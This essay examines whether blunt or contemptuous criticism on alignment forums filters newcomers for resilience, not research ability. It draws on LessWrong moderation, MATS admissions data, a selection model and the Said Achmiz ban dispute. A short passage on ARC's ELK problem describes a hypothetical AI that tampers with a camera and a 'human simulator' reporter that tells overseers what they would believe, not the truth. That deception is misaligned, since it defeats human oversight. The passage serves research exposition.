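# Does harsh criticism select alignment researchers for thick skin instead of ability?

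## What the claim says and where the criticism happens

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Some of the work is experimental, and involves training models, probing them and measuring how they behave. In conceptual alignment research, researchers ask what the alignment problem is and what a solution would look like, relying mainly on argument and theory. Often no experiment could settle whether a conceptual proposal is any good, so its standing depends heavily on what other researchers think of it. Newcomers tend to face that judgement early, often in public and sometimes bluntly.

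Some people in and around alignment research argue that harsh criticism is a bad filter because it keeps people who can shrug off a hostile reply and drives away capable people who cannot. Whether they are right depends on exactly what they are claiming and on the stage at which newcomers face the criticism.

### How a newcomer's idea gets judged

Much alignment research appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where readers comment and vote on posts. Anyone can submit to LessWrong, but a member of the site's team reads every new user's first post or comment before it goes live. *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023) explains this process and lists common reasons for rejection, including introductory-level AI content, neglect of earlier discussion and muddled reasoning. Previously, the moderators often let weak first posts through and left other users to vote them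 down. They described the change as easier on newcomers, who would now at worst get some feedback from the team. Rejected posts remain visible in a public log.

Other judgements come in conversation. Nicholas Kross, commenting on the alignment researcher John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), wrote that one talk at a conference and a chance meeting with a senior researcher had ended Kross's attachment to some early ideas. Kross had mistaken whole research topics for ideas, and then set out to study the key problems in more depth.

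Another setting is the application to a training programme such as MATS, which places about 120 new alignment researchers with about 100 mentors in each cohort. According to one applicant's account, *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, the first stage requires a CV, two essays and the names of referees, and takes one to three hours. MATS also advises applicants to build a track record by publishing blog posts, and recommends LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for feedback. A newcomer who stops posting after a bad reception therefore has less to show when applying.

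### Why critics look for the one case that fails

Much of this criticism follows a habit of thought from computer security. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) illustrates it with a children's ant farm. The box held a card instead of ants, and the company would mail ants to the address written on the card. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could be mailed, while Schneier, a security specialist, noticed that a customer could have live ants sent to anyone.

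*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation, applies the habit to AI. A careful programmer who fears that an attacker will read a file of passwords might encrypt the file and hide the key. A programmer with security mindset avoids relying on the file's secrecy by storing only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that lets the computer check a password but that a thief can't use to log in. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. He argues that the designer should build something that does no harm at any speed of improvement, rather than guess the speed and build for that. To a critic trained in this habit, "that failure is unlikely" is a weak defence. johnswentworth calls this defence a common newcomer's mistake, because the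 critic's example usually stands for a broad class of failures and the newcomer argues only about the example.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the habit into a procedure, the builder-breaker method. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and it carries out a plan whose predicted picture looks good to humans. Some plans would produce a good picture by tampering with the camera. The predictor must in some sense contain the information that tampering took place, since it forecasts the picture correctly. The problem is to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions honestly from that information. A builder proposes ways to do this and a breaker looks for cases in which they fail. One round goes like this:

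1. The builder proposes a scheme: train the reporter on situations so simple that humans are sure of the right answers, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a specific way in which the predictor and the humans might each reason about the vault.
3. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case, namely translate the predictor's information into human terms.
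4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. This "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. In the simple training situations people are always right, so the good and the bad reporter give identical answers and the training data cannot separate them.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's case is implausible or inconsistent.

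If the builder wins that argument, the breaker must find another case; otherwise, the builder needs another scheme. A single failing case rules out a scheme, however improbable the case is. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for this strictness. A scheme that works for AI of human-level ability might fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving little time to develop another. Researchers can also make progress faster by studying simplified worst cases on paper than by waiting for experiments. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* shows that the method can be less strict by extending it to probabilistic reasoning, where the likelihood of a counterexample matters.

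The same LessWrong post treats the human simulator as one instance of a very common kind of counterexample. A critic can therefore reply with just the words "human simulator", which an insider can expand into a page of argument but a newcomer may read as a mere dismissal. Two strangers in a comment thread also have no obligation to continue to step five, where the builder can respond.

Repetition shortens the answers further. In a post labelled subjective and tentative, johnswentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some variant of training an AI to help align AI, such as one that interprets another AI's internals or finds the flaws in another AI's plan. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied beneath the post that these were reasonable directions, but amounted to "entire research topics unto themselves". Even if Hubinger is right, an experienced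 reader will have answered the same proposal many times before.

The volume of submissions adds to the pressure. In a refusal notice, LessWrong tells the author that many AI essays arrive every day and that the moderators cannot review them all thoroughly. It also gives possible language-model authorship as a reason for refusal. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* complains that such posts are clogging the site. A tired reader with a long queue will write short replies to both good and bad newcomers.

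### A standard, a manner and contempt

Discussions of harsh criticism often fail to distinguish a high standard, a blunt manner and contempt. Suppose a newcomer proposes the scheme from step one above. One critic explains that a human simulator would do equally well in training and asks how the proposal rules it out. A second writes, "Doesn't work, human simulator." A third writes that people who need this explained should not be working on alignment. All three make the same objection and hold the proposal to the same standard, but the second is blunt, and the third shifts from criticizing the idea to criticizing the person.

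Harsh criticism here means criticism that is blunt, dismissive or contemptuous. A demanding standard stated politely does not count. ARC set such a standard in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited the public to compete. ARC wanted a strategy for which it could think of no counterexample, and it said that many people could potentially contribute. LessWrong's refusal notice is also polite and includes instructions for trying again. Yudkowsky, by contrast, introduced *AGI Ruin* (2022), a widely discussed list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". LessWrong users have argued at length over how much bluntness the site should tolerate.

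Critics can slide more easily from criticising ideas to criticising people if they believe that some people have more natural talent for a kind of thinking. In the MIRI dialogue, the security professional warns that her listener may not grasp the difference between ordinary paranoia and security mindset even after hearing it explained, since some minds take to that kind of thinking more easily than others. She grants that practice helps, and her remark isn't contemptuous. But a critic who holds this view can easily take one weak proposal as evidence about what its author will ever be able to do.

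The distinction between a verdict and its tone matters because a newcomer who leaves after a polite and correct rejection has fallen short of a standard, and a gentler tone would not have changed the verdict. A departure counts as an effect of harshness only if a politer version of the same verdict would have prevented it. Such departures are hard to identify because the newcomer receives the verdict and the tone in the same message.

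### Three strengths of the claim

Two further terms need fixing. Thick skin is the disposition to keep working and publishing after harsh criticism, whether it comes from a calm temperament, from confidence or from indifference to what others think. Ability is the capacity to produce alignment research that turns out to be correct and useful. With these, the claim can take three forms:

1. Harsh criticism selects for thick skin as well as ability.
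2. This costs the field capable people.
3. Harsh criticism selects for thick skin instead of ability.

For harsh criticism to select for thick skin as well as ability, it only has to make the more sensitive of two equally able newcomers more likely to leave. A field where this happens could still consist of very able people. How much the selection favors thick skin over ability depends on how many newcomers the criticism drives out and how closely the two traits are correlated.

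For harsh criticism to reduce the field's output, some of those who left must also have been able to do good research, and their replacements must have done less of it. Training places are scarce, so someone else usually takes a departing applicant's place, and the loss is the difference between what the two people would contribute. That difference might be large in conceptual research, if the person who left would have had an idea that occurred to nobody else.

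Harsh criticism would select for thick skin instead of ability only if it carried almost no information about the quality of the work, or if newcomers reacted so much more to its tone than to its content that ability hardly affected who stayed. The story of one gifted person who quit after a cruel comment is some evidence that harsh criticism does harm, but very little evidence that the field sorts people without regard to ability.

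johnswentworth recommends that newcomers look for holes in their own plans, and adds that this first requires "not being too emotionally attached" to them. If doing alignment research well takes this kind of detachment, some of what looks like selection for thick skin is selection for ability. But detachment from one's ideas may not be the same trait as thick skin, since a person can drop a refuted idea without regret and still find contempt unbearable.

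All three forms of the claim are about selection effects, which are changes in a group's average that come from who enters and who leaves. These are easy to confuse with treatment effects, which are changes that an experience causes in the people who go through it. For example, members of a running club that trains at six o'clock on winter mornings may be fitter than their neighbours because unfit people join and soon stop coming, which is selection, or because the running made them fit, which is treatment. Somebody would have to measure everyone's fitness on joining and keep track of who dropped out, because observing the club on a single morning can't distinguish the two effects.

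In the same way, established alignment researchers who seem unmoved by harsh replies may always have been like that, while people who were more easily hurt left the field. Or years of such replies may have hardened them, which could happen without anyone leaving. The field can also lose work through treatment effects, since someone may stay but publish less, or publish only what looks safe.

### Where people can be lost

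People can drop out before they ever post, because they see how others fare and decide to keep their ideas to themselves. This self-selection, a person's own decision to enter, stay out or leave, leaves almost no record. In *Issue with AI alignment*, a newcomer whose post LessWrong's moderators had refused wondered how many other users this had happened to. The public log of refusals can be used to answer at least part of that question, but there is no log of drafts that people never submitted.

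Others post once, get a refusal, a run of downvotes or a curt comment, and do not come back. johnswentworth had the impression that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to work on something plausibly useful. If that is even roughly right, a first post reveals little about what its author could eventually do, and filtering people by their first posts can sort them by ability only crudely. Much of the outcome would then depend on whether they persist after harsh replies, which is what thick skin means.

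Still others fail to find a mentor or money. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, 804 reached review by mentors, 189 appeared on at least one mentor group's ranked list and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of applicants. The 1,399 who didn't reach the mentors' review were eliminated largely by a language model's scores, not by a senior researcher's rudeness.

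A selection process can also go wrong without any harshness. MATS (2026) compared application data with the ratings that mentors later gave to fellows. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in across three cohorts, but had essentially no correlation with mentors' later ratings of fellows' work. Only people who were good enough to be admitted received ratings, which tends to shrink any correlation, but MATS still recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it. Noise in selection surely causes some capable people to be rejected at this stage, and they shouldn't be counted among the people the field loses to harsh criticism.

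Harsh criticism could still affect selection indirectly. In the same analysis, references from AI safety organisations carried the strongest signal of any type of reference, and people who withdrew from the field's conversations after a bad experience are less likely to have such a reference. Rejected applicants can also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants, about 26%, had applied to an earlier cohort.

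Applicants without a mentor can seek a grant and work alone. For years one option was the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that they were stepping back and shutting it down. Its successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, makes early-stage grants to individuals and organisations, typically between $10,000 and $150,000, and describes its funding as tolerant of failure. Such a grant pays for a researcher's time but does not provide a supervisor, so recipients may depend on forum comments for most of their feedback.

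## How a filter can select on the wrong trait

Selection loses some capable people through noise alone. The complaint about harsh criticism is that it loses more of them by making staying depend partly on thick skin. A small statistical model lets us calculate how large this additional loss would be, and when there would be none. Nobody has measured the model's inputs for alignment research, so the numbers below are illustrative. They show how the parts of the argument depend on one another, but not how much harm harsh criticism actually does.

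### The model

In a simple model, each newcomer has two scores, ability A and thick skin T. Both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of newcomers then score between −1 and 1 on each trait, and about one in 44 scores above 2. The correlation between the traits is ρ. If ρ is 0, thick skin and ability are unrelated. If ρ is positive, thick-skinned people tend to be more able, and if it is negative, they tend to be less able.

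A third score decides who stays:

S = aA + tT + e·noise

The weight a is the influence of ability, which helps people stay because better proposals get better verdicts. The weight t is the influence of thick skin. Noise is a random draw, also standard normal, that stands for luck of every kind, such as a tired reviewer or a job offer from another field, and e is its weight. The people with the highest S stay, up to a fraction p of all newcomers. Their average ability takes three steps to find:

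1. Work out how closely S tracks ability. The covariance of A and S is a + tρ, and the variance of S is a² + t² + 2atρ + e². The correlation between them is therefore r = (a + tρ)/√(a² + t² + 2atρ + e²).
2. Work out how far above average the stayers are on S. Measured in standard deviations of S, the answer is λ, the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by p. When 20% stay, the cutoff is 0.84, the height of the curve there is 0.28, and λ is 1.40.
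3. Multiply the two. The stayers' mean ability is r·λ standard deviations above that of the average newcomer.

Only the ratios between a, t and e matter, since doubling all three leaves r unchanged.

Personnel psychologists have used a version of this formula since 1949 to put a money value on hiring tests (Cabrera and Raju, 2001, *Utility Analysis*). This version multiplies a test's correlation with job performance by the same λ. Breeders call λ the selection intensity, and Groen Kennisnet's *from selected proportion to selection intensity* lists its values for p from 0.01% to 50%.

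### What a weight on thick skin costs

Suppose ability and luck count equally (a = e = 1) and 20% of newcomers stay. Thick skin has no influence in a gentle filter (t = 0) but counts as much as ability in a harsh one (t = 1).

| Filter | ρ | r | Mean ability of those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle (t = 0) | any | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Harsh (t = 1) | 0 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Harsh (t = 1) | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
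| Harsh (t = 1) | −0.3 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

When ability and thick skin are unrelated, the harsh filter lowers the stayers' mean ability from 0.99 to 0.81 and raises their mean thick skin from 0 to 0.81. They are still far abler than the average newcomer, so finding many clever people in the field doesn't show whether the filter is a good one. *The Impact of Competition on Outcomes of Score-Based College Admissions* (2026) finds the same tradeoff in a model of university entry, where giving more weight to one trait raises it among the admitted students and lowers the other.

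When ρ is 0, thick skin works exactly like extra noise in the evaluator's judgment. Lu and Smits (2026) prove in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that when an evaluator has a fixed number of places to fill, increasing the scale of the evaluator's error never raises the mean value of the people selected or the share of them who exceed any given standard. Their proof doesn't require normal distributions.

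Mean ability is about 18% lower under the harsh filter for every p, but the absolute gap widens as fewer newcomers stay. If half stay, mean ability is 0.56 under the gentle filter and 0.46 under the harsh one. If 5% stay, the figures are 1.46 and 1.19. A field could make up the loss by attracting more people. Under the harsh filter, mean ability reaches 0.99 when about 11% of newcomers stay, so the field would need nearly twice as many newcomers to fill the same number of places.

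In practice, even a gentle filter puts some weight on thick skin, because polite rejection hurts too and some people give up after it. If t is 0.5 under polite criticism, mean ability is 0.93, and moving to the harsh filter lowers it by about an eighth of a standard deviation.

### When thick skin improves the filter

If ρ is positive, thick skin is evidence of ability. A proposal gives a critic one noisy measure of its author's ability, and the author's persistence after criticism gives a second. If the second measure is good enough, a filter that uses both selects for ability better than one that uses only the proposal.

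In the worked case, the harsh filter matches the gentle one when (1 + ρ)/√(3 + 2ρ) = 1/√2, which gives a correlation ρ between ability and thick skin of about 0.37. At ρ = 0.3, the harsh filter is still slightly worse, with a mean ability of 0.96 against 0.99 for the gentle one. At ρ = 0.5, the harsh filter selects people with a higher mean ability, 1.05, even though it also selects for thick skin.

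The 0.37 threshold applies at a weight of t = 1. At t = 0.5 a correlation of about 0.22 is enough, and at a very small weight almost any positive correlation will do. At t = 2 the correlation has to exceed 0.5. If selection depends almost entirely on thick skin, the correlation has to exceed 0.71, because thick skin then has to predict ability better than the critics' verdicts do. A defender of harsh criticism therefore has to show that the correlation is strong enough for the weight that harshness puts on resilience, not just that good researchers tend to be resilient. Only evidence on people can show how strong the correlation is.

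ρ could also be negative if capable newcomers doubt themselves more, because they see more of the flaws in their own proposals, and this doubt makes harsh replies harder to bear. At ρ = −0.3, the harsh filter's mean falls to 0.63, about a third below the gentle filter's.

### The ablest newcomers

Averages can hide what happens to a few exceptional people. When ρ is 0 and newcomers are exactly two standard deviations above average in ability, the gentle filter loses 21% of them through bad luck alone, while the harsh filter loses 35%.

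That extra loss depends heavily on how thick-skinned the newcomer is. The harsh filter loses 68% of such highly able newcomers if they are one standard deviation below average in thick skin, but only 6% if they are one standard deviation above. A person of average ability who is one standard deviation above average in thick skin has a 32% chance of staying, the same as the highly able person with thinner skin.

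Under the harsh filter, S has a standard deviation of √3, so the cutoff for the top 20% is 0.84 × 1.73, or 1.46. The able but thin-skinned newcomer starts with 2 − 1 = 1 and needs more than 0.46 from luck. That happens 32% of the time, so the filter removes this person the other 68% of the time. Under the gentle filter, the cutoff is 1.19, and the same person starts with 2 and stays unless luck falls below −0.81.

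So a story about a brilliant newcomer who left after a cruel reply could come from either filter. Evidence against harshness would have to show that able people who leave are more often thin-skinned than able people who stay.

### When blunt critics reveal more

So far harshness has changed only t. Some people defend it by arguing that it also raises a, because blunt critics reveal more about what is wrong with an idea. *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue*, a LessWrong post, argues that politeness is largely about hiding information that someone wants hidden. A newcomer who hears only that a proposal is "interesting" may keep working on it for a year. If critics speak plainly, their verdicts distinguish good proposals from bad ones more clearly, and whether a newcomer stays depends more on ability.

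Suppose bluntness raises a from 1 to 1.5 and t from 0 to 1, with ρ at 0. The harsh filter then selects for ability slightly better than the gentle one, with an r of 1.5/√4.25 = 0.73 against 0.71 and a mean ability of 1.02 against 0.99. For the harsh filter to match the gentle one, bluntness has to raise the weight of ability by about 41%.

The harsh filter also loses fewer of the highly able newcomers, 19% compared with 21% for the gentle filter. But it loses 40% of those who are one standard deviation below average in thick skin, nearly twice as many as the gentle filter does.

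The field needs to strike this bargain only if politeness removes information from criticism. If critics could give the same detailed objections without the harsh manner, a would be 1.5 and t would be 0, and mean ability would rise to 1.16. That gain is much bigger than the one from bluntness, so the defence of harshness works only if critics can't be both tactful and candid. In the comments on *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue*, several readers said that they can be. One pointed out that polite phrases often convey the whole message, because both sides know what they mean. Another examined the post's example, in which the physicist Richard Feynman told Niels Bohr bluntly that an idea would not work while everybody else was too scared to object. Nobody in the story says "I don't think that will work", so it compares bluntness only with silence and can't show that bluntness is better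 than a frank but polite objection.

Grant review is a better-documented case of a filter whose merits and faults come together. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and on balance their information helped decisions at least as much as their bias hurt them. Partiality is a different fault from rudeness, but the tradeoff is the same, because removing a flawed judge can make decisions worse if that judge also knows the most.

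### Why current researchers are a misleading sample

People who argue about harsh criticism usually base their case on the researchers they know. Those researchers all got through the filter, and that alone can distort what they seem to have in common.

*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) uses two coins and a bell to illustrate the problem. Someone tosses both coins and rings the bell if at least one comes up heads. The coins have no influence on each other, but a listener who hears the bell and sees a tail on one coin knows that the other shows a head. Among the tosses that rang the bell, the two results are therefore negatively correlated. This kind of misleading correlation, caused by looking only at cases that passed a filter, is called collider bias.

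Ability and thick skin behave like the coins. If the two traits are unrelated among newcomers (ρ = 0), their correlation among those who stay after the harsh filter is about −0.35. This is because thin-skinned people have to be very able or very lucky to get through, while thick-skinned people have less need of either. Of the newcomers who are one standard deviation below average in thick skin, about 4% stay, and their mean ability is 1.5. Of those one standard deviation above average, 37% stay, and their mean ability is 0.7. Anyone who met only the people who stayed would wrongly conclude that sensitive people make better researchers.

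The distortion can also hide a real correlation between thick skin and ability. If ρ is 0.3 among newcomers, the correlation among survivors of the harsh filter is about −0.11. If ρ is 0.37, the value at which harshness breaks even, the correlation among survivors is about −0.04, too small to notice in everyday acquaintance. An established researcher who says that thick skin has nothing to do with ability may be right about their colleagues but wrong about newcomers.

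Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test for the effect*, simulated a starker case in which 1,000 applicants received two unrelated scores and the top 20% on the sum were admitted, with no luck involved. Among those admitted, the scores correlated at −0.71. The formula gives −0.64 for a very large pool, but a sample of 200 admitted people can easily differ by that much. Selection also made one of the scores look less predictive, since its correlation with later performance was 0.57 among all applicants and only 0.37 among the admitted.

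This happens in real data too. In a long-running study of families in the English county of Avon, Munafò and colleagues found no link between a mother's genetic score for smoking and whether she had a degree. They then looked at a subgroup of about a thousand mothers and children whom researchers had chosen for their complete DNA samples. Mothers in this subgroup had 20% higher odds of having a degree if their smoking score was one standard deviation higher. Smokers were less likely to be in the subgroup and graduates were more likely to be, so selection can explain why the link appeared there but not in the full group.

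### Which assumptions matter

Some features of the model are conveniences, and changing them alters only the numbers. Others affect the conclusion.

The model keeps p fixed, as if everyone who left were replaced. That suits a training programme with a set number of places better than a forum, where no one limits how many people may post. Suppose harsh criticism also discourages people in general, so that only 10% stay instead of 20%. With t = 1 and ρ = 0, mean ability is then 1.01, a little higher than under the gentle filter. But the field is half the size and has lost 56% of the newcomers who were two standard deviations above average in ability. Lu and Smits prove a related result for a fixed bar: more noise can raise the average of those selected even while selection mistakes do more harm. With bell curves and an error unrelated to value, this happens only if more than about 80% of people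 would clear the bar without noise. A high average is therefore weak evidence of a good filter when the number of people who stay can change.

Assuming a single judgement is another simplification, and it understates the harm done by harsh criticism. Newcomers face many judgements over several years. Luck partly averages out over repeated judgements, but thick skin affects every one. If the field kept the top 20% on the average of five independent judgements, mean ability would be 1.28 under the gentle filter and 0.94 under the harsh one. That gap of 0.34 is almost double the 0.18 from a single judgement. In practice, people often leave after one bad experience, before luck can average out.

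The assumption of bell curves matters most at the extremes. Imagine that 5% of newcomers stay regardless of criticism, that their ability is average, and that everybody else faces the gentle filter. Mean ability among those who stay is 0.73 if 30% of all newcomers stay, and 0.81 if 20% stay. If only 10% stay, it drops to 0.72, because half of them are people who would stay regardless. If 5% stay, only those people are left, and mean ability is 0. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, found the same rise and fall in a model of repeated selection on performance, where performance is skill plus noise. One condition for the eventual fall is that the noise in one period depends on the noise in the period before, as it does when the noise includes a lasting trait such as thick skin.

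*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper about flawed reward signals in AI training, proves that selection can fail when the error in a score is unrelated to value and is extreme much more often than value is. As selection becomes ever stricter, the average value of those selected approaches the population average. This can't happen with bell curves, a case that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classes as benign. That paper adds that the outcome also depends on how error and value are related. The model above is therefore optimistic about very strict filters if alignment attracts even a few people who are immune to criticism.

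In the model, high ability can also make up for thin skin. That is reasonable for someone who posts a good idea and gets a good verdict, but not for someone who never posts, since no critic has seen the idea. Suppose fear of harsh replies keeps half of newcomers from posting, regardless of their ability. To fill the same number of places, the field must keep 40% of those who do post, and mean ability falls to 0.68, lower than under the harsh filter. Ability and thick skin are nonetheless uncorrelated among the people who remain, because each trait affected a separate stage of selection. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* reports that collider bias was quite small in simulations where the two causes independently multiplied the chance of selection in this way. The absence of a negative correlation therefore doesn't show that harsh criticism is harmless.

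Finally, able people may have better alternatives. *When your top choice turns you down* calculates how much the average ability of those hired falls when some applicants decline, and treats refusals by the highest scorers as a separate case. A newcomer with a good job offer elsewhere needs less provocation to leave, which corresponds to a lower value of a in the model. With a = 0.5, t = 1 and unrelated traits, mean ability is only 0.47.

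### What would separate the weak claim from the strong one

The weakest form of the claim is that harsh criticism selects for thick skin as well as ability, which is true only if t is higher under harsh criticism than under polite criticism. The field loses capable people as a result only if ρ is also below the break-even value and any extra candour is too small to compensate. The strongest form, that harsh criticism selects for thick skin instead of ability, requires a to be close to 0. With a = 0.2, t = 1 and ρ = 0, the stayers' mean ability is 0.20 and their mean thick skin is 0.98.

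Studying only established researchers can mislead, because selection changes how traits correlate with success among the people selected. Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022) show this in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*. Among 540 players in the 2018 National Basketball Association season, they found no significant correlation between height and success, even within playing positions. Height matters in basketball, but a short player reaches the league only by excelling in other ways. Huber and colleagues also simulated ten million applicants to a degree programme. When admissions officers gave weight to a test that predicted nothing, admitted applicants' scores correlated negatively with completing the degree. So where one strength can offset another in selection, the lack of a negative correlation is a sign that the trait is useful.

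This test is ambiguous for thick skin. A clear negative correlation between thick skin and the quality of later work, around −0.35, would suggest that the field has been selecting on a trait of little value. A correlation near zero could mean that thick skin doesn't affect who stays, that it does but also correlates with ability at about 0.4, or that fear of posting removes people at a separate stage. It could even mean that the strongest form of the claim is close to true. With a = 0.2, the correlation among stayers is only about −0.10, because when a filter ignores ability, high ability can do almost nothing to make up for thin skin.

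As with the running club, researchers can tell these cases apart only with a record of everyone's traits on arrival, before any criticism, and of who later left. They could then estimate t by checking whether thin-skinned newcomers left more often than thick-skinned ones of equal ability, and a by checking whether less able newcomers left more often than abler ones with equally thick skin. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) used a version of this check on scientists whose grant applications narrowly failed or succeeded, comparing the earlier records of those who remained. Because thick skin may also help people through polite rejection, the comparison has to include newcomers who received similar verdicts in different tones.

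## Who is deterred from posting, or stops after a first response

Evidence from alignment's own forums is mostly testimony, which varies widely in strength. The strongest comes from people describing their own decisions, such as an author who explains that they held back an essay because of a particular critic. A moderator's report of other people's complaints is weaker, because the moderator may have misremembered them, and a guess about how many more people feel the same way is weaker still. All three kinds appear in a LessWrong dispute that ran for years and ended with the ban of a single commenter.

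### The ban of Said Achmiz

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, announced in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025) that he was banning Achmiz, a prolific commenter, for three years. Habryka estimated that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year, for about seven years, trying to change how Achmiz commented.

Habryka often asked people who post, comment or only read on LessWrong what they thought of its culture. He writes that more than half the time, they gave one of two impressions. Some praised the site as a no-nonsense place that forces people to get their arguments in order. Others found posting unrewarding because commenters harshly criticize a minor point in a post that took great effort, and imply that its author is stupid. Habryka thinks both impressions are right, and says that comments by Achmiz had often contributed to them. The figure of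 over half includes praise as well as complaints, so it doesn't show how many people were put off.

He describes a typical bad thread with Achmiz in steps:

1. Achmiz asks a question, or hints at a fault, in a way that makes the author look negligent if no answer comes.
2. The author writes a long explanation.
3. Achmiz dismisses it as inadequate or confused.
4. The author tries again, and Achmiz suggests that the failure to answer properly confirms his original point.
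5. Somebody asks what standard he is using to judge the author.
6. Achmiz answers that he is discussing only the subject matter and judging nobody.
7. The author gives up, feels that many people on the site hate them, and probably doesn't post again.

One of Habryka's examples is a 2018 comment by Achmiz on Benjamin Hoffman's post about good explanations. Achmiz placed two of Hoffman's remarks side by side and added only "Hm." Habryka took this as a veiled accusation, while a defender of Achmiz took it as a relevant objection that skills in adventure stories are a poor model for teaching real ones. The comment contains no rude words, so whether it counts as harsh depends on whether the reader hears contempt in it.

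Habryka argues that authors tire first because a critic risks little. The critic doesn't have to assert anything and can leave at any time, while the author feels obliged to reply. His best guess is that a reply good enough to satisfy readers takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. At that ratio, four commenters who spend ten minutes each create more than three hours of work for the author. That much work would drive out people who are short of time as well as people with thin skin.

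Votes may make the experience worse. Habryka suspects that about three replies into a thread, nearly all the votes come from moderators and a few very active users, and an author can easily mistake their downvotes for the opinion of the whole site. He hadn't checked this against voting records.

### What Achmiz and Davis answered

In a reply beneath the announcement, Achmiz objected that Habryka had presented a disagreement about how to run a forum as a failure to learn. He pointed out that he had written almost 6,000 words of explanation in the yeast thread, where Habryka accused him of making little effort. He also rejected a comparison with a heckler at a mathematics seminar who keeps asking questions that others can easily answer. He suggested testing the comparison by finding every comment in which he had asked for examples and counting how often somebody readily supplied them. A low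 count would be hard to interpret, because some authors may have had no examples while others may not have wanted another exchange with him.

Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz, published a longer defence, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, in May 2026. Davis argues that Habryka's two impressions can't be separated, because a forum can force people to get their arguments in order only if commenters point out whatever is wrong, including things the author considers minor. Davis also observes that the dissatisfied authors, as Habryka paraphrased them, never claimed that the commenters were mistaken.

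Davis responds to the point about the fivefold burden by arguing that checking a claim is often easier than producing one, that an honest author should welcome probing questions, and that readers can downvote bad ones. These are good reasons for a forum to tolerate such questions, but weaker reasons for an author to keep posting, because the author does all the work of answering while every reader shares the benefit.

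The two sides also disagreed about whether authors may ignore a question. In 2020 Achmiz wrote that an author who doesn't answer a simple request for clarification should be assumed to be ignorant. He later explained that someone else could answer instead, and that people should feel free to ignore comments they think are bad. An author who saw only the first statement would feel more pressure to reply than Achmiz says he intended.

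### Who actually left

The factual dispute began in June 2025, when Achmiz asked which useful authors he had discouraged. Habryka guessed more than half of the authors with over ten posts on which Achmiz had commented. He named Yudkowsky, the bloggers Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich, the writer Elizabeth van Nostrand and himself, and said there were dozens more.

After the ban, Achmiz said that he knew of no case in which a leading author had truly cited him as a top reason for not wanting to post. Habryka then found a case in which Duncan Sabien, who had written many successful posts, had told Achmiz that a particular essay was not on LessWrong because of him specifically. At the time, Sabien had no way to keep Achmiz out of the discussion.

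Davis went through the authors whose views could be checked and concluded that only Sabien was an unambiguous example.

| Author | What the author said about Achmiz | Stated effect on the author's own posting |
|---|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | His style destroys collaborative inquiry | Kept an essay off LessWrong |
| Elizabeth van Nostrand | It would be good if he left | None in the words quoted |
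| Trinley Goldenberg | His comments have an unpleasant sneer | None in the words quoted |
| DirectedEvolution | One of three people who most clearly made the site worse to use | None in the words quoted; opposed site-wide bans on such grounds |
| Lukas Gloor | His questions were among the most off-putting things about the site | None in the words quoted; a year later, had liked several of his comments |
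| Scott Alexander | No direct opinion, and no memory of dealing with him | None |
| Jacob Falkovich | A bad impression became a good one | None |

Alexander later added that he trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation they might have had in 2019. Habryka also acknowledged that Hoffman, who was plainly upset by the yeast thread and left the site, had said Achmiz was not a major reason for leaving.

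Habryka also quoted a count that another moderator, Raymond Arnold, had made from memory two years before the ban. Arnold recalled complaints about Achmiz from seven users outside the moderation team who each had at least 2,000 karma, the points users earn from others' votes. One said they had left because of Achmiz. Three or four others called him a central example of a pattern that made them take part less or kept them from having important conversations on the site.

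The claim that there were no examples was wrong, but Habryka's guess of more than half has little support. Two of the five people he named turned out to be doubtful cases, which also makes the dozens he didn't name less credible. Arnold's count is more specific, and if it is accurate, Achmiz drove away at least one established user and led several more to contribute less. Achmiz also commented far more than most people, so the number of complaints doesn't show how often one of his comments discouraged someone. Habryka says he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors, based on what he had seen himself.

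The dispute is weaker evidence about ability. LessWrong's moderators had picked 16 of Sabien's posts for promotion, 12 of van Nostrand's, and none of DirectedEvolution's 144. So some of the people who disliked Achmiz's comments were very good at writing for LessWrong. But writing well for LessWrong doesn't show that someone can produce correct and useful alignment research, and none of the complaints quoted by either side mentions an alignment proposal that went unwritten. Sabien also doesn't seem timid. Arnold named him and Achmiz as the two users who had probably drawn the most complaints since the site's relaunch.

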